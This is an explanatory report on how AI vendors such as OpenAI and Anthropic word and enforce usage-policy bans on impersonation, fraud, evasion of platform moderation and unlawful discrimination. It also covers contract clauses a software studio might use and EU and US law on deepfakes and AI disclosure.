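# AI vendors' refusals to build or supply systems for impersonation, moderation evasion, fraud and unlawful discrimination

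## What a vendor's refusal policy is and who can refuse

A refusal policy is an artificial intelligence (AI) vendor's stated rule about the projects it will not take on and the uses it will not serve. A vendor is any company that supplies AI to others, whether it trains models, resells them, puts them inside an application or writes software for a single client. The most familiar form of refusal policy is the usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy. It is a binding list of uses that customers must avoid, ranging from weapons to plagiarism and including deceptive impersonation, fraud, evasion of content moderation and unlawful discrimination.

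### One request and the companies behind it

Suppose a property firm wants a bot that phones people in the voice of a well-known local broadcaster and invites them to a sales event. The firm hires a studio to build it. The studio rents a calling platform from an application maker, the application maker gets its language model through a cloud reseller, and the reseller has it from the developer that trained it. (The cloned voice may well come from a second developer, with rules of its own.)

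Whether anyone should refuse depends on facts missing from the request. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar the use of a person's voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, bars convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they are not. The job may be acceptable, but only if the broadcaster has signed a release and the call opens by saying that it is automated.

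The studio is best placed to find out, because it knows the client and the purpose and can ask to see the release. It can also turn down the work before anyone writes any code. The application maker sees an account, a script and perhaps some recordings, and can close the account. It must also follow its suppliers' usage policies. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), published by the software company Optro, lists those of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) side by side.

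AWS develops its own models and resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Its Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to depict a person's voice or likeness without consent, including when they use third-party models. However, AWS has a limited view of what customers do. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks may look for breaches of its own policies or the developers', and the company stores or reviews inputs and outputs only in limited circumstances. An automated check of a polite sales script, for example, is unlikely to reveal whose voice will read it.

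The developer of a model offered through Amazon Bedrock may see nothing of how customers use it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS runs the models in accounts that developers cannot enter, so they have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. At most, they may receive anonymised figures from the automated checks, according to an earlier version of AWS's *Abuse detection* page. A developer that sells directly sees more. Anthropic, for example, has a team that monitors use and can warn, slow down or cut off a customer, but the team sees prompts and outputs, not the conversation in which the client explained what the calls were for.

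The developer does control who gets its model. Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has required prior approval for any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model to power its features does not need this approval, so the calling platform in the example would not either. A studio that refuses stops one project, and the client can try another studio. A developer usually has much less information than a studio, but its refusal can shut out every business downstream.

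### Declining to build, declining to supply, and model refusal

An AI company can refuse to build a system or refuse to supply one. A studio refuses to build when it turns down a commission, so the bot is never made. A vendor refuses to supply when it withholds a working product from a customer or bars its use for a particular purpose. The best-known recent case falls outside the four uses covered in this report. According to TechTarget's *Business vs provider AI software restrictions to know*, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the partnership ended in early 2026.

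A model can also refuse a request without anyone at the company considering the case. When someone asks it for a script in the broadcaster's name, it declines because its developer trained it to. Many vendors add separate filters that block an output even when the model doesn't refuse.

A model's refusal or answer does not settle what the vendor's policy permits. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It matters more to a studio that the policy may still prohibit using a script the model has written. The AWS Public Sector Blog notes that built-in safeguards differ between model families, and even between versions of the same model, and cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate business need.

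### Which document binds whom

Vendors spread their rules over several documents, only some of which are contractually binding. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Kevin Klyman, 2024), a study of the companies that develop large general-purpose models, distinguishes the usage policy from the other documents roughly as follows.

| Document | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
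| Terms of service | The contract for a hosted product | Customer and vendor |
| Usage policy | Forbidden and restricted uses | Customers, once the terms or licence incorporate it |
| Model licence | Conditions for copying and running a model | Whoever accepts the licence |
| Model behaviour policy | How the model itself should respond | No customer; it guides the developer's training and filters |
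| Model card | A model's intended and out-of-scope uses | Nobody, in the ordinary case |

People most often confuse the usage policy with the model behaviour policy. Klyman's example is that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid customers to generate rude text. A model card's warning that some use is "out of scope" can look like a prohibition, but a customer who ignores it has usually broken no agreement.

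In practice, several documents apply at once. Anyone who uses OpenAI's web-browsing agent has accepted usage policies, service terms and terms of use, according to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products, most of whom have presumably never seen it. Vendors usually reach these users through a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a customer to impose the vendor's restrictions on its own customers.

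All of this binds the customer far more than the vendor. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access but does not promise to, and it grants selected partners exceptions case by case. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. In a post that preceded the study, Klyman warned that such private contracts give regulators and the public a false picture, because they can read only the published policy.

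### The four uses in plain words

Deceptive impersonation means misleading others by posing as a real person or organisation, or by passing an AI off as a human. The operators of some accounts that OpenAI banned in early 2026 posed as law firms and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Fraud is deception for gain, such as a fake online shop that takes payment and ships nothing. Fraud and impersonation often overlap. If the sales bot with the broadcaster's cloned voice starts asking for bank details, it is being used for both.

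Moderation evasion means getting content, accounts or apps past the rules and checks of the platform that hosts them. For example, a client might want a tool that keeps rewriting a banned advert until it passes a social network's filter. Jailbreaking, which means tricking the vendor's own model into misbehaving, is a different practice that vendors usually forbid in a separate clause.

Unlawful discrimination takes two forms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a letting agent orders a screening tool that drops applicants with foreign-sounding names. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Ranking the same applicants by postcode could have that effect, and the agent might not realise it.

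### Counting the prohibitions

Klyman's study remains the broadest count of what these policies forbid, although it describes the industry as of April 2024. For each developer on a list, Klyman looked for restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's main model, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. This search produced 30 policies. Klyman went through each line by line, drew the categories from the policies' wording, then went through them all again to check the coding. Klyman ignored differences in verbs when defining categories, so a ban on generating, promoting or distributing spam counted once, as spam. The resulting grid shows which of 127 restrictions each of the 30 developers imposed.

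Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, as did harassment or abuse. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Fewer policies mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons and surveillance (7 each) and plagiarism (4). Anthropic's policy had the most restrictions, at 69. Cohere and OpenAI had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6.

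Those totals don't rank the policies by strictness. All 30 policies forbid content that breaks the law, so the nine that never mention discrimination still rule out much unlawful discrimination. The totals also depend on wording. OpenAI's current policy covers "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in a single line, while Anthropic's covers those subjects and some others in fifteen entries under two headings.

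The number of restrictions in a policy does not show how strictly the developer enforces it. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for other developers. Klyman suggests that a long list may be less of a burden for them because they often cannot enforce it against individual users. At the time, Google, whose policy was included in the study, had disclosed taking no enforcement action under that policy.

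Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on that scale. Michels, Millard and abou Farhat (2026), in *Chat Ts&Cs*, surveyed 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, but they compared legal terms rather than counting forbidden uses. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five providers' terms from November 2025 under fifteen headings, none of them specifically for discrimination. All five providers prohibited illegal activity, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had terms on misinformation.

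The researchers marked Anthropic as covering all fifteen categories, but they had started with Anthropic's terms and drawn the categories from Anthropic and OpenAI, so that result was close to guaranteed. Their summary table leaves DeepSeek blank on fraud, although their text says all five vendors have some language on fraud, deception or scams. Because even careful researchers can be inconsistent about whether a policy covers fraud at all, small differences between totals deserve little weight.

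### Why vendors write these rules, and who carries the blame

Vendors' refusal policies stem partly from legal requirements. China requires providers of generative AI to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, but Klyman interpreted it in 2024 as not requiring them to enforce those policies.

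Liability and reputation probably account for more. Over 40 of the 127 restrictions concern content that may be illegal, and Klyman infers that developers want to reduce their liability. More policies restricted misinformation than child sexual abuse material, which suggests to Klyman that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm. Commercial interest also plays a part. In 2024, 22 of the 30 developers barred customers from training other models on their outputs or building a competing service, and OpenAI's 2026 policy has a long, separate section on training rival models.

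Ethical motives are harder to isolate, since a company that wants to prevent harm and one that fears lawsuits will write much the same clause about scams. A few rules, such as Anthropic's ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its own models, are difficult to explain without an ethical motive.

Klyman argued that usage policies move the burden of risky uses from the company that builds or distributes a technology to the person who uses it. He pointed to Meta's licence for its Llama models, which requires users to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) extended this criticism to the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. All six made the user solely responsible, and liable, for both inputs and outputs, and none explained how a user could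 meet that responsibility.

They object that the user controls only the prompt, while the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. The user cannot inspect the filters that screen it, and may lose the account if the result breaks a rule. The pattern extends well beyond six services. Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and found that virtually all the terms let the provider demand compensation from users who break their promises about copyright, even unknowingly.

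OpenAI, for its part, describes responsible use as "a shared priority" and points to its own monitoring, moderation tools for developers and appeals process. Despite the criticism, Klyman grants that a clear rule can dissuade people even when nobody enforces it, because most users are not bad actors and corporate customers are wary of legal risk. An indemnity determines whether the vendor or the customer pays, but it does not by itself stop the person who answered the phone from suing the vendor.

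Outsiders can't easily check how far vendors keep their commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. One of the most opaque areas was what happens to models after release.

For fraud and impersonation, the reply seems mostly right. The property firm knows whether the broadcaster agreed, and the developer couldn't find that out however much control it had over the model. The critics have the better case on discrimination. An employer can buy a tool that ranks job applicants, follow every instruction, and still reject people because of a pattern the model learned in training, which only the developer could have tested for.

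## How a prohibition is drafted

A word or two in the clause on impersonation can determine whether a property firm's sales bot breaks a usage policy. Most prohibitions have up to seven parts: the people they bind, a verb, an object, a qualifier that narrows the forbidden conduct, a carve-out that exempts a legitimate use, a catch-all for whatever the list leaves out, and a sanction. Vendors rarely put all seven in one place. They tend to put the verb in a bullet point and the sanction in the introduction, several pages away.

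### The parts of a clause

Anthropic's current ban on impersonation has all seven, if one borrows the catch-all from another section of the policy.

| Part | Wording | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "anyone who submits inputs" | Binding only account holders would leave out the end users of a customer's app |
| Verb | "impersonate", "create" | Adding "build tools for" would reach a software supplier as well as the impostor |
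| Object | "real individuals or entities", "fake personas or accounts" | Dropping fake personas would permit an invented lawyer |
| Qualifier | "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin" | Requiring financial gain would permit a hoax |
| Carve-out | "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" | Deleting "clearly disclosed" would let a hoaxer plead satire afterwards |
| Catch-all | "any other applicable laws or regulations" | Without it, an unlisted crime might not breach the policy |
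| Sanction | "warn", "throttle", "limit", "suspend", "terminate" | With termination alone, the vendor could not respond mildly to a mild breach |

The first part matters to a studio because a client that only receives finished recordings submits no inputs. Anthropic's policy therefore does not bind the client, and the studio must do so through its own contract. Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their software agents do, including when the agents act through browsers and other tools with little supervision. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, points out that a customer therefore can't plead that the agent acted on its own.

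The verbs in a ban determine how many of the people involved in a scheme it covers. Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade customers to "generate content for" scams and phishing. A studio that used Claude to write a scam's dialling software, but left the script to its client, would not have broken that rule, though a separate clause on products that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour might have applied. The current version begins "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content for", which clearly covers writing the software. The discrimination clause has been broadened too. The 2024 version covered only promoting discriminatory practices, so it did not apply to an employer that quietly rejected applicants on discriminatory grounds. The current version also covers engaging in such practices.

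OpenAI mostly avoids choosing a verb by banning "any use for" a list of nouns. Where it does choose one, the verb affects who the rule covers. Its October 2025 policy barred the "provision" of advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without a professional's involvement. The current policy bars "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so it applies to whoever builds or offers the tool, and apparently not to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

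Changing the object of a prohibition can also change what it covers. In 2025 OpenAI required human review before anyone automated high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing. It now refers to "actions", including transactions and submissions. Under the older wording, a landlord could have argued that a person decided to evict and the software only filed the papers.

Qualifiers cause the most argument, because they usually concern consent or a state of mind. Anthropic's 2024 clause covered misleading people about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". A signed release from the broadcaster would have taken the sales bot outside that clause, even if listeners thought the broadcaster was on the phone. A separate line, however, forbade passing a machine off as a human. The current clause has no consent qualifier, so the test is whether the audience is misled. OpenAI's rule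 on likenesses applies only when consent is missing and confusion is possible. A release therefore takes the bot outside that rule, and only general words such as "deceit" still cover it.

Some qualifiers are much harder to prove than others. Anthropic's ban on products that use deception "with the intent of causing emotional harm" requires evidence of what someone meant. Its ban on tools "designed to" enable deceptive campaigns requires evidence of purpose, which a specification or sales page may supply. Anthropic's rules for a directory of connectors, add-on programs that link Claude to outside services, go further and say that connectors must not be "designed to facilitate or easily enable" a violation. A bulk account creator made for honest software testing is not designed to facilitate a violation, but it could well be barred because it easily enables one.

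The effect of an exemption depends on where it appears in the policy. Anthropic permits authorised security testing, but this exemption covers only the section on computer systems. The ban on phishing is in the section on fraud, which has no such exemption. A bank that wants to train its staff by sending them fake phishing emails therefore has to argue that a drill is not fraud, though it would probably win. Likewise, OpenAI exempts ordinary apps from its approval rule for intermediaries, but the rest of its policies still apply to those apps, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes.

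Catch-all clauses vary in how much discretion they give the vendor. Anthropic introduces each list with "This includes", which makes the entries examples of a wider ban. OpenAI may withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so a customer can dispute whether the belief was reasonable. Merchants who sell through ChatGPT's shopping features have less protection, because OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) let the company remove a listing "for any reason".

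The last part, the sanction, also has a trigger. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) allowed the company to warn a customer, adjust the safety settings or suspend access if it discovered a violation. The next versions provided for throttling, suspension or termination if Anthropic learned that customers "have violated" the policy. Since November 2026, Anthropic has needed only to "suspect that you may have violated" it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, observes that the same revision added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access, though the warning was restored from the 2023 policy. The lower threshold is the bigger change for a business customer, because the policy now allows Anthropic to interrupt its service over a mistaken suspicion.

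### One line or fifteen sections

OpenAI groups most of its prohibitions under four broad aims, such as protecting people and respecting privacy, and states nearly all of them as short noun phrases. It covers fraud and impersonation in a single line, without defining any of the terms. Anthropic's policy has fifteen sections of universal prohibitions, followed by requirements for high-risk uses and extra guidelines for products such as chatbots.

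The difference is clearest for a studio whose client wants software to run hundreds of invented supporters on social media. OpenAI's one line covers the client's deceit. It probably also covers the studio's work, but the studio has to infer this from the words "any use for". OpenAI's separate section on training rival models states that the restrictions apply to work done "for another party". The fraud rule has no such wording, and a determined lawyer might argue from this omission that it doesn't cover work done for a client.

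Anthropic's policy is less ambiguous. Its section on deceptive campaigns forbids customers to use its products to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" tools designed for such campaigns, to market or sell those tools, or to seek funding for them. A studio that asks Claude to draft an investor pitch for such a tool has broken the policy even if nobody builds it. Because the ban applies to the use of Anthropic's products, it covers a tool that Claude helped write even if it runs on another company's model, but not a tool that the studio made and sold without Claude.

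OpenAI's short rules only partly provide the advantage usually claimed for short rules, that they leave no gaps for customers to exploit. The policy forbids circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards but doesn't mention getting past other platforms' moderation, so OpenAI would have to treat that as deceit or spam. Anthropic expressly forbids circumventing the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Its lists of prohibited conduct are also open-ended, because they use the words "This includes".

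Short rules can also forbid too much. Taken literally, OpenAI's bans on "impersonation" and "political campaigning" cover a comedian's impression and a candidate's speech. OpenAI narrows both bans in other documents. Its guidance on ChatGPT agent limits the first to impersonation "without consent or legal right" and gives fake storefronts and false reviews as examples of deceit. A help article allows campaigns to use OpenAI's services to draft speeches and talking points that a person will deliver, an exception that customers could not infer from the policy alone.

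One drawback of detailed prohibitions is that they can overlap. Anthropic addresses impersonation in its sections on disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes, but exempts parody only in the first. A satirist has to read all three to find out that a spoof of a politician, labelled as one, is probably acceptable, because the other two apply to content that misleads people or creates false appearances.

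The detailed style is better for anyone deciding whether to take on a job, because a studio can show a client the relevant wording before work begins. The vendor loses little, since both companies have kept catch-all clauses broad enough to cover unforeseen schemes. Those clauses also limit how predictable either policy can be.

### What the revisions added and loosened

Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026, and its site gives 12 November as the effective date. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. According to the post, state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic merged the rules against this from several sections into one.

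The older versions largely support this. The 2023 policy already banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and misleading reviews, and the 2024 policy banned fake reviews and comments. Neither mentioned planting content for search engines and AI systems to draw on, or raising money for deceptive tools. The nearest equivalent in 2024 was a ban on content that promoted the sale of "fraudulent or deceptive products". Cornelißen argues that even a clarification matters, because a client or a legal department can now hold a product team to the explicit wording.

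Other changes loosened the rules. In 2024 Anthropic banned its customers from promoting any candidate or party and from lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, after users complained that it also hindered policy research and civic education. Rijo found that the November 2026 version also drops the ban on personalised targeting and no longer treats automatically published news content as high-risk.

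Rules on lending and selling have moved in the same direction. The 2024 policy named multi-level marketing, payday loans and title loans. The current one names pyramid schemes and "predatory lending" as examples of exploitative practices, and states that it does not "categorically prohibit" any industry. A lawful payday lender can reasonably take this to mean that it may apply. Businesses were banned outright in 2023 from automating decisions about jobs, housing and credit, but may now do so with human review and disclosure.

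OpenAI went through a similar change earlier. Its changelog records that in February 2021 it clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", which banned a type of product regardless of how people used it. By October 2022 it had adopted what it called an outcomes-based approach. Since then, its revisions have focused on different rules. The line on fraud and impersonation is the same in the policies of October 2025 and November 2026, while the rules on training rival models have expanded into their own section.

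Businesses that build on these models have to keep track of changes to the vendors' policies. Nexcur's *Anthropic Usage Policy and Commercial Terms Review Log* (2026) describes how one small builder reviews Anthropic's terms every quarter for changes that could affect projects it has already scoped or promises it has made to clients. Quarterly reviews may be too infrequent, because Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its latest policy and OpenAI gave 30, so a firm could work under new rules for weeks before reading them.

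### Exceptions for selected customers

Carve-outs are open to everyone who meets their terms, unlike the exceptions that both companies make for particular customers.

OpenAI's current policy has a section on approved uses, which the October 2025 version lacked. The company may exempt specific partners from "certain restrictions" if it considers an otherwise prohibited use beneficial to society. It weighs the partner's identity, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions, so a studio can't rely on a competitor's approval or reuse its own for the next client. Approval may also require written terms.

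The policy's only example of an exception is for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Even there, OpenAI keeps some limits, including a ban on mass domestic surveillance. It does not state which other restrictions it would waive. The wording does not rule out waiving the restriction on fraud and impersonation, and some cases might justify it, such as a regulator that wants realistic scam calls to test how banks respond.

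Anthropic makes an exception only for governments. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic alone makes that judgement, and the policy does not list any prohibitions that such a contract must keep. A private company with an equally good reason cannot get a comparable exception. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences adjust the automated blocks on a customer's requests but do not change the prohibitions.

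Case-by-case exceptions make a strict general rule more tolerable. If the policy instead listed every deserving case, dishonest customers could claim to fit one. But deciding case by case means that two customers can make the same request and get different answers, and the one who is refused may never learn why.

### What a studio needs in its contract

A vendor's policy gives the vendor rights against the studio but doesn't give the studio any against its client. If the studio signs a contract to deliver the sales bot and then refuses to finish it, the studio may itself be in breach. Five contract terms deal with most of this risk, although how far courts will enforce them varies by country.

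The first is a client warranty, a promise that certain facts are true. "The client will obey all laws" is a weak version, because the parties may spend months arguing about what the law required. A better version has the property firm warrant that the broadcaster has signed a release covering synthetic speech in telephone sales, and attach the release. If the release is forged or covers only radio adverts, the breach is easy to show.

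The studio also needs a flow-down clause that binds its clients to its suppliers' policies, and it can model the clause on Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the agreement, and its terms for customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with that policy. The studio's clause should refer to each policy as its supplier amends it. If the clause were tied to the September 2025 text, it would allow the client to do things for which the studio could now lose its access.

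Clients may object to being bound by rules that a third company can change with a month's notice. A fair compromise is to let them end the contract if a change makes the product useless to them.

The studio's right to stop work should have the same trigger as its supplier's. Anthropic can suspend the studio on suspicion, so if the studio can stop only after the client has broken a rule, it may be left with no model and a continuing duty to deliver. The clause should let the studio pause on reasonable suspicion, ask for evidence, and terminate if the client doesn't provide it. The studio may need that evidence for its supplier anyway. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use.

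Payment on termination affects whether a studio will use that right. Suppose a studio is to be paid only on delivery of a ten-week project and discovers in week nine that the broadcaster never agreed. Refusing to continue would cost it the whole fee. A clause requiring payment for completed work, plus any costs the studio can't cancel, removes much of the temptation to carry on. Honest clients will want protection from a studio that simply changes its mind, and payment by completed stage is one way to provide it.

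Finally, an indemnity makes the client cover claims by third parties, such as a lawsuit by the broadcaster. It is useful when an established company has been careless about a release. It helps very little against a fraudster, whose company may have no money or no longer exist by the time victims sue, so the right to stop is far more useful when the studio suspects fraud. In many legal systems, an indemnity also won't protect a studio that knew what it was helping with.

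### One refusal clause in three versions

Suppose a studio wants to publish a refusal clause and repeat it in its contracts. It has received three requests. The property firm wants its sales bot, which will open each call by saying that it is automated, and the firm has a signed release from the broadcaster. A seller of slimming pills wants a tool that keeps rewording rejected adverts until a social network accepts one. A letting agent wants software that ranks applicants partly by postcode.

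The vague version is short:

> We do not take on unethical, deceptive or harmful work.

The narrow version is more exact:

> We will not write content that we know a client intends to use for criminal fraud, to impersonate a person without consent, or to reject people because of their race or sex.

The balanced version is longer:

> We will not design, build, adapt or maintain a system if we know or have good reason to suspect that its purpose or likely effect is to mislead people about who is addressing them or whether they are dealing with a human; to obtain money or property by deception; to get content or accounts past a platform's rules; or to discriminate unlawfully, whether or not anyone intends it. This does not prevent disclosed parody, the disclosed use of a voice with its owner's consent, or testing that a platform has authorised. If we have doubts, we may pause work and ask for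 evidence. If we do not receive it within ten working days, we may end the contract and charge for work completed.

| Request | Vague | Narrow | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales bot with release and disclosure | Depends on who decides | Accept | Accept |
| Tool that rewords rejected adverts | Depends on who decides | Accept | Refuse |
| Ranking applicants by postcode | Probably accept | Accept | Pause and ask for evidence |

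The vague clause looks strict but mainly leaves the decision to whoever answers the email. One partner may find any cloned voice deceptive, while another may accept it because the broadcaster consented and the introduction is honest. The pill seller will say the adverts are truthful and the filter is faulty. The studio will probably accept postcode ranking because it doesn't sound harmful. If the studio refuses halfway through a project, it will have to persuade a court or an arbitrator that the work was "unethical".

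The narrow clause is predictable, but it allows every request under review. The advert tool is software, and the clause covers only content. The clause also requires a known intention to commit a crime, and getting past a filter may not be a crime. The postcode ranking doesn't reject anyone "because of" race, even if it has the effect of excluding people of a particular race. The sales bot is rightly allowed, but it would also be allowed if it claimed to be the broadcaster speaking live, because the clause depends on consent alone.

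Under the balanced clause, the studio can build the sales bot if the disclosure stays in the script. The letting agent has to show what the postcodes add and how the ranking affects different groups. The studio can then drop the postcodes, or keep them if the evidence justifies it. The studio refuses the advert tool as the seller describes it, because its purpose is to get the same rejected claims past the network's reviewers. It could build software that finds and removes the offending claims, if the seller wanted that.

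Even this wording has a weakness, because "good reason to suspect" depends on what the studio knows, and a studio that asks no questions will seldom have reason to suspect anything. The studio learned about the letting agent's postcodes only because the agent happened to mention them.

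## Impersonation of real people and AI that poses as human

A studio that adopts the balanced clause promises not to mislead people about who is addressing them or whether they are dealing with a human. A company can commit either deception without the other. For example, it might clone someone's voice without their consent but label the result as AI. A helpdesk bot called Emma can pass for human even if it isn't modelled on a real person.

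### Consent, a misled audience and missing disclosure

Vendors' rules cover three cases, and each has its own usual fault and remedy.

| Case | What usually makes it forbidden | What usually makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a real person's voice or face | The person did not consent, and people could take the copy for the original | Consent, a clear label, or both |
| Posing as an organisation | The message misleads people about who sent it | The organisation's authority to use its name |
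| Letting people believe an AI is human | Nobody told them otherwise | Disclosure at the start |

Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, to copy Joe Biden's voice and sent voters a recorded phone message discouraging them from voting. Brookman (2025) described the case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, on behalf of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products. The call misled voters about who was speaking and used Biden's voice without his permission. Voters would still have been misled if Biden had approved the recording. If the call had opened by saying that the voice was synthetic, fewer people would have believed it, but Biden could still have objected to the use of his voice.

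Organisations differ slightly from individuals because they always speak through someone else. A bank may hire a contractor whose bot says it is calling from the bank. This does not materially mislead customers, since the bank takes responsibility for the call, but it would be a scam if a stranger did the same without the bank's permission. Inworld AI, which sells tools for building AI applications, makes this distinction in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which bars impersonating an individual or organisation "without consent or legal right".

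Copying a style is usually allowed. OpenAI's likeness rule mentions a person's image and voice, and a columnist's turns of phrase are not obviously either. Anthropic's ban applies only when the writing is falsely attributed or misleads its audience, so a client can ask for an article in a famous columnist's style but can't publish it under the columnist's name.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's likeness rule covers uses that "could confuse authenticity", so the company need not show that the customer fooled anyone or meant to. But because the rule is about authenticity, an obvious caricature should fall outside it even if the subject objects to it.

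Anthropic exempts only "clearly disclosed" parody, satire and fiction, so satire may not qualify if the satirist relies on the audience to recognize it. For a novel about a real president, the word "novel" on the cover is presumably enough disclosure.

Anthropic bans passing a bot off as human, and a separate rule requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents that talk directly to external users to disclose that they are AI. Anthropic accepts a notice at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and the notice doesn't have to name Claude. A bot that never raises the subject might comply with the ban, but it breaks the disclosure rule. A phone call has no screen for a notice, so the sales bot has to give it aloud at the start.

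OpenAI's current policy has no equivalent rule, but it does forbid customers to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials, so a bot may not claim to be a solicitor. A bot that lets callers assume it is a human clerk breaks the policy only if OpenAI counts failing to correct them as "deceit".

Inworld AI's disclosure rules conflict. Its general rules require customers always to disclose AI "clearly and prominently", but its developer rules make an exception when the AI is obvious from the context. The developer rules apply in addition to the general ones, so the stricter rule should prevail, but a developer who reads only the developer section will wrongly conclude that the exception applies.

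### The law in the European Union

European law requires much of this disclosure regardless of a vendor's policy. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but barely changed these disclosure duties. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that deadline has passed.

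The Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and must tell people when image, audio or video content is a deepfake.

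The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears authentic or truthful. Consent and intent to deceive do not affect whether content counts as a deepfake. Deployers must also consider who will see the content, including children and older people if they are a foreseeable part of the audience.

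In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic spokesperson counts. OpenAI's likeness rule protects only "someone", so it doesn't cover an invented spokesperson. The Commission's approach makes sense as policy, because a viewer can't tell whether the person in an advert is real. But it stretches the meaning of "existing", and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

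Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI "nudification" applications and systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, and labelling does not make them lawful. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Goodwin connects the ban to investigations of platforms over the spread of deepfakes, and gives X and its chatbot Grok as an example.

### The law in the United States

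American protection is patchier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule against impersonating government and businesses. The rule did not cover impersonating private individuals when Consumer Reports (2025) petitioned the agency to extend it. Consumer Reports also said that no federal law specifically prohibited making an AI copy of someone's voice without consent. The rule therefore covered a caller who pretended to be from a bank but not one who pretended to be the bank's customer, though general laws against fraud and deception might still apply.

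The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal rights over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. OpenAI has said it supports the bill, according to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing. Tennessee already passed its own law, the ELVIS Act, in 2024. Scientific American's *Who Owns Your Voice in the Age of AI?* explains that the act aims to protect voice actors, famous or not, from unfair exploitation of their voices, including by AI clones. Pennsylvania and Washington have laws on digital forgery.

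Contracts can be stricter than statutes. The agreement that ended the Hollywood actors' strike in 2023 prohibits film-makers from using a digital replica of an actor without explicit consent in each case. A studio could include the same requirement in its release form, so that a broadcaster's consent to one sales campaign would not cover the next.

### Four hard cases

The broadcaster's signed release satisfies OpenAI's likeness rule but doesn't remove the European disclosure duty. One of the European Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results, which the executive presumably approved. If the property firm operates in the EU, it must disclose that the voice is synthetic. It should also reconsider its opening line, "This is an automated call", which could describe a recording that the broadcaster made in person.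 The Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start of a call and does not regard a tone as sufficient by itself. It also expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. One sentence would cover all of this: "You're speaking to an AI system from [firm], using [broadcaster]'s voice with permission."

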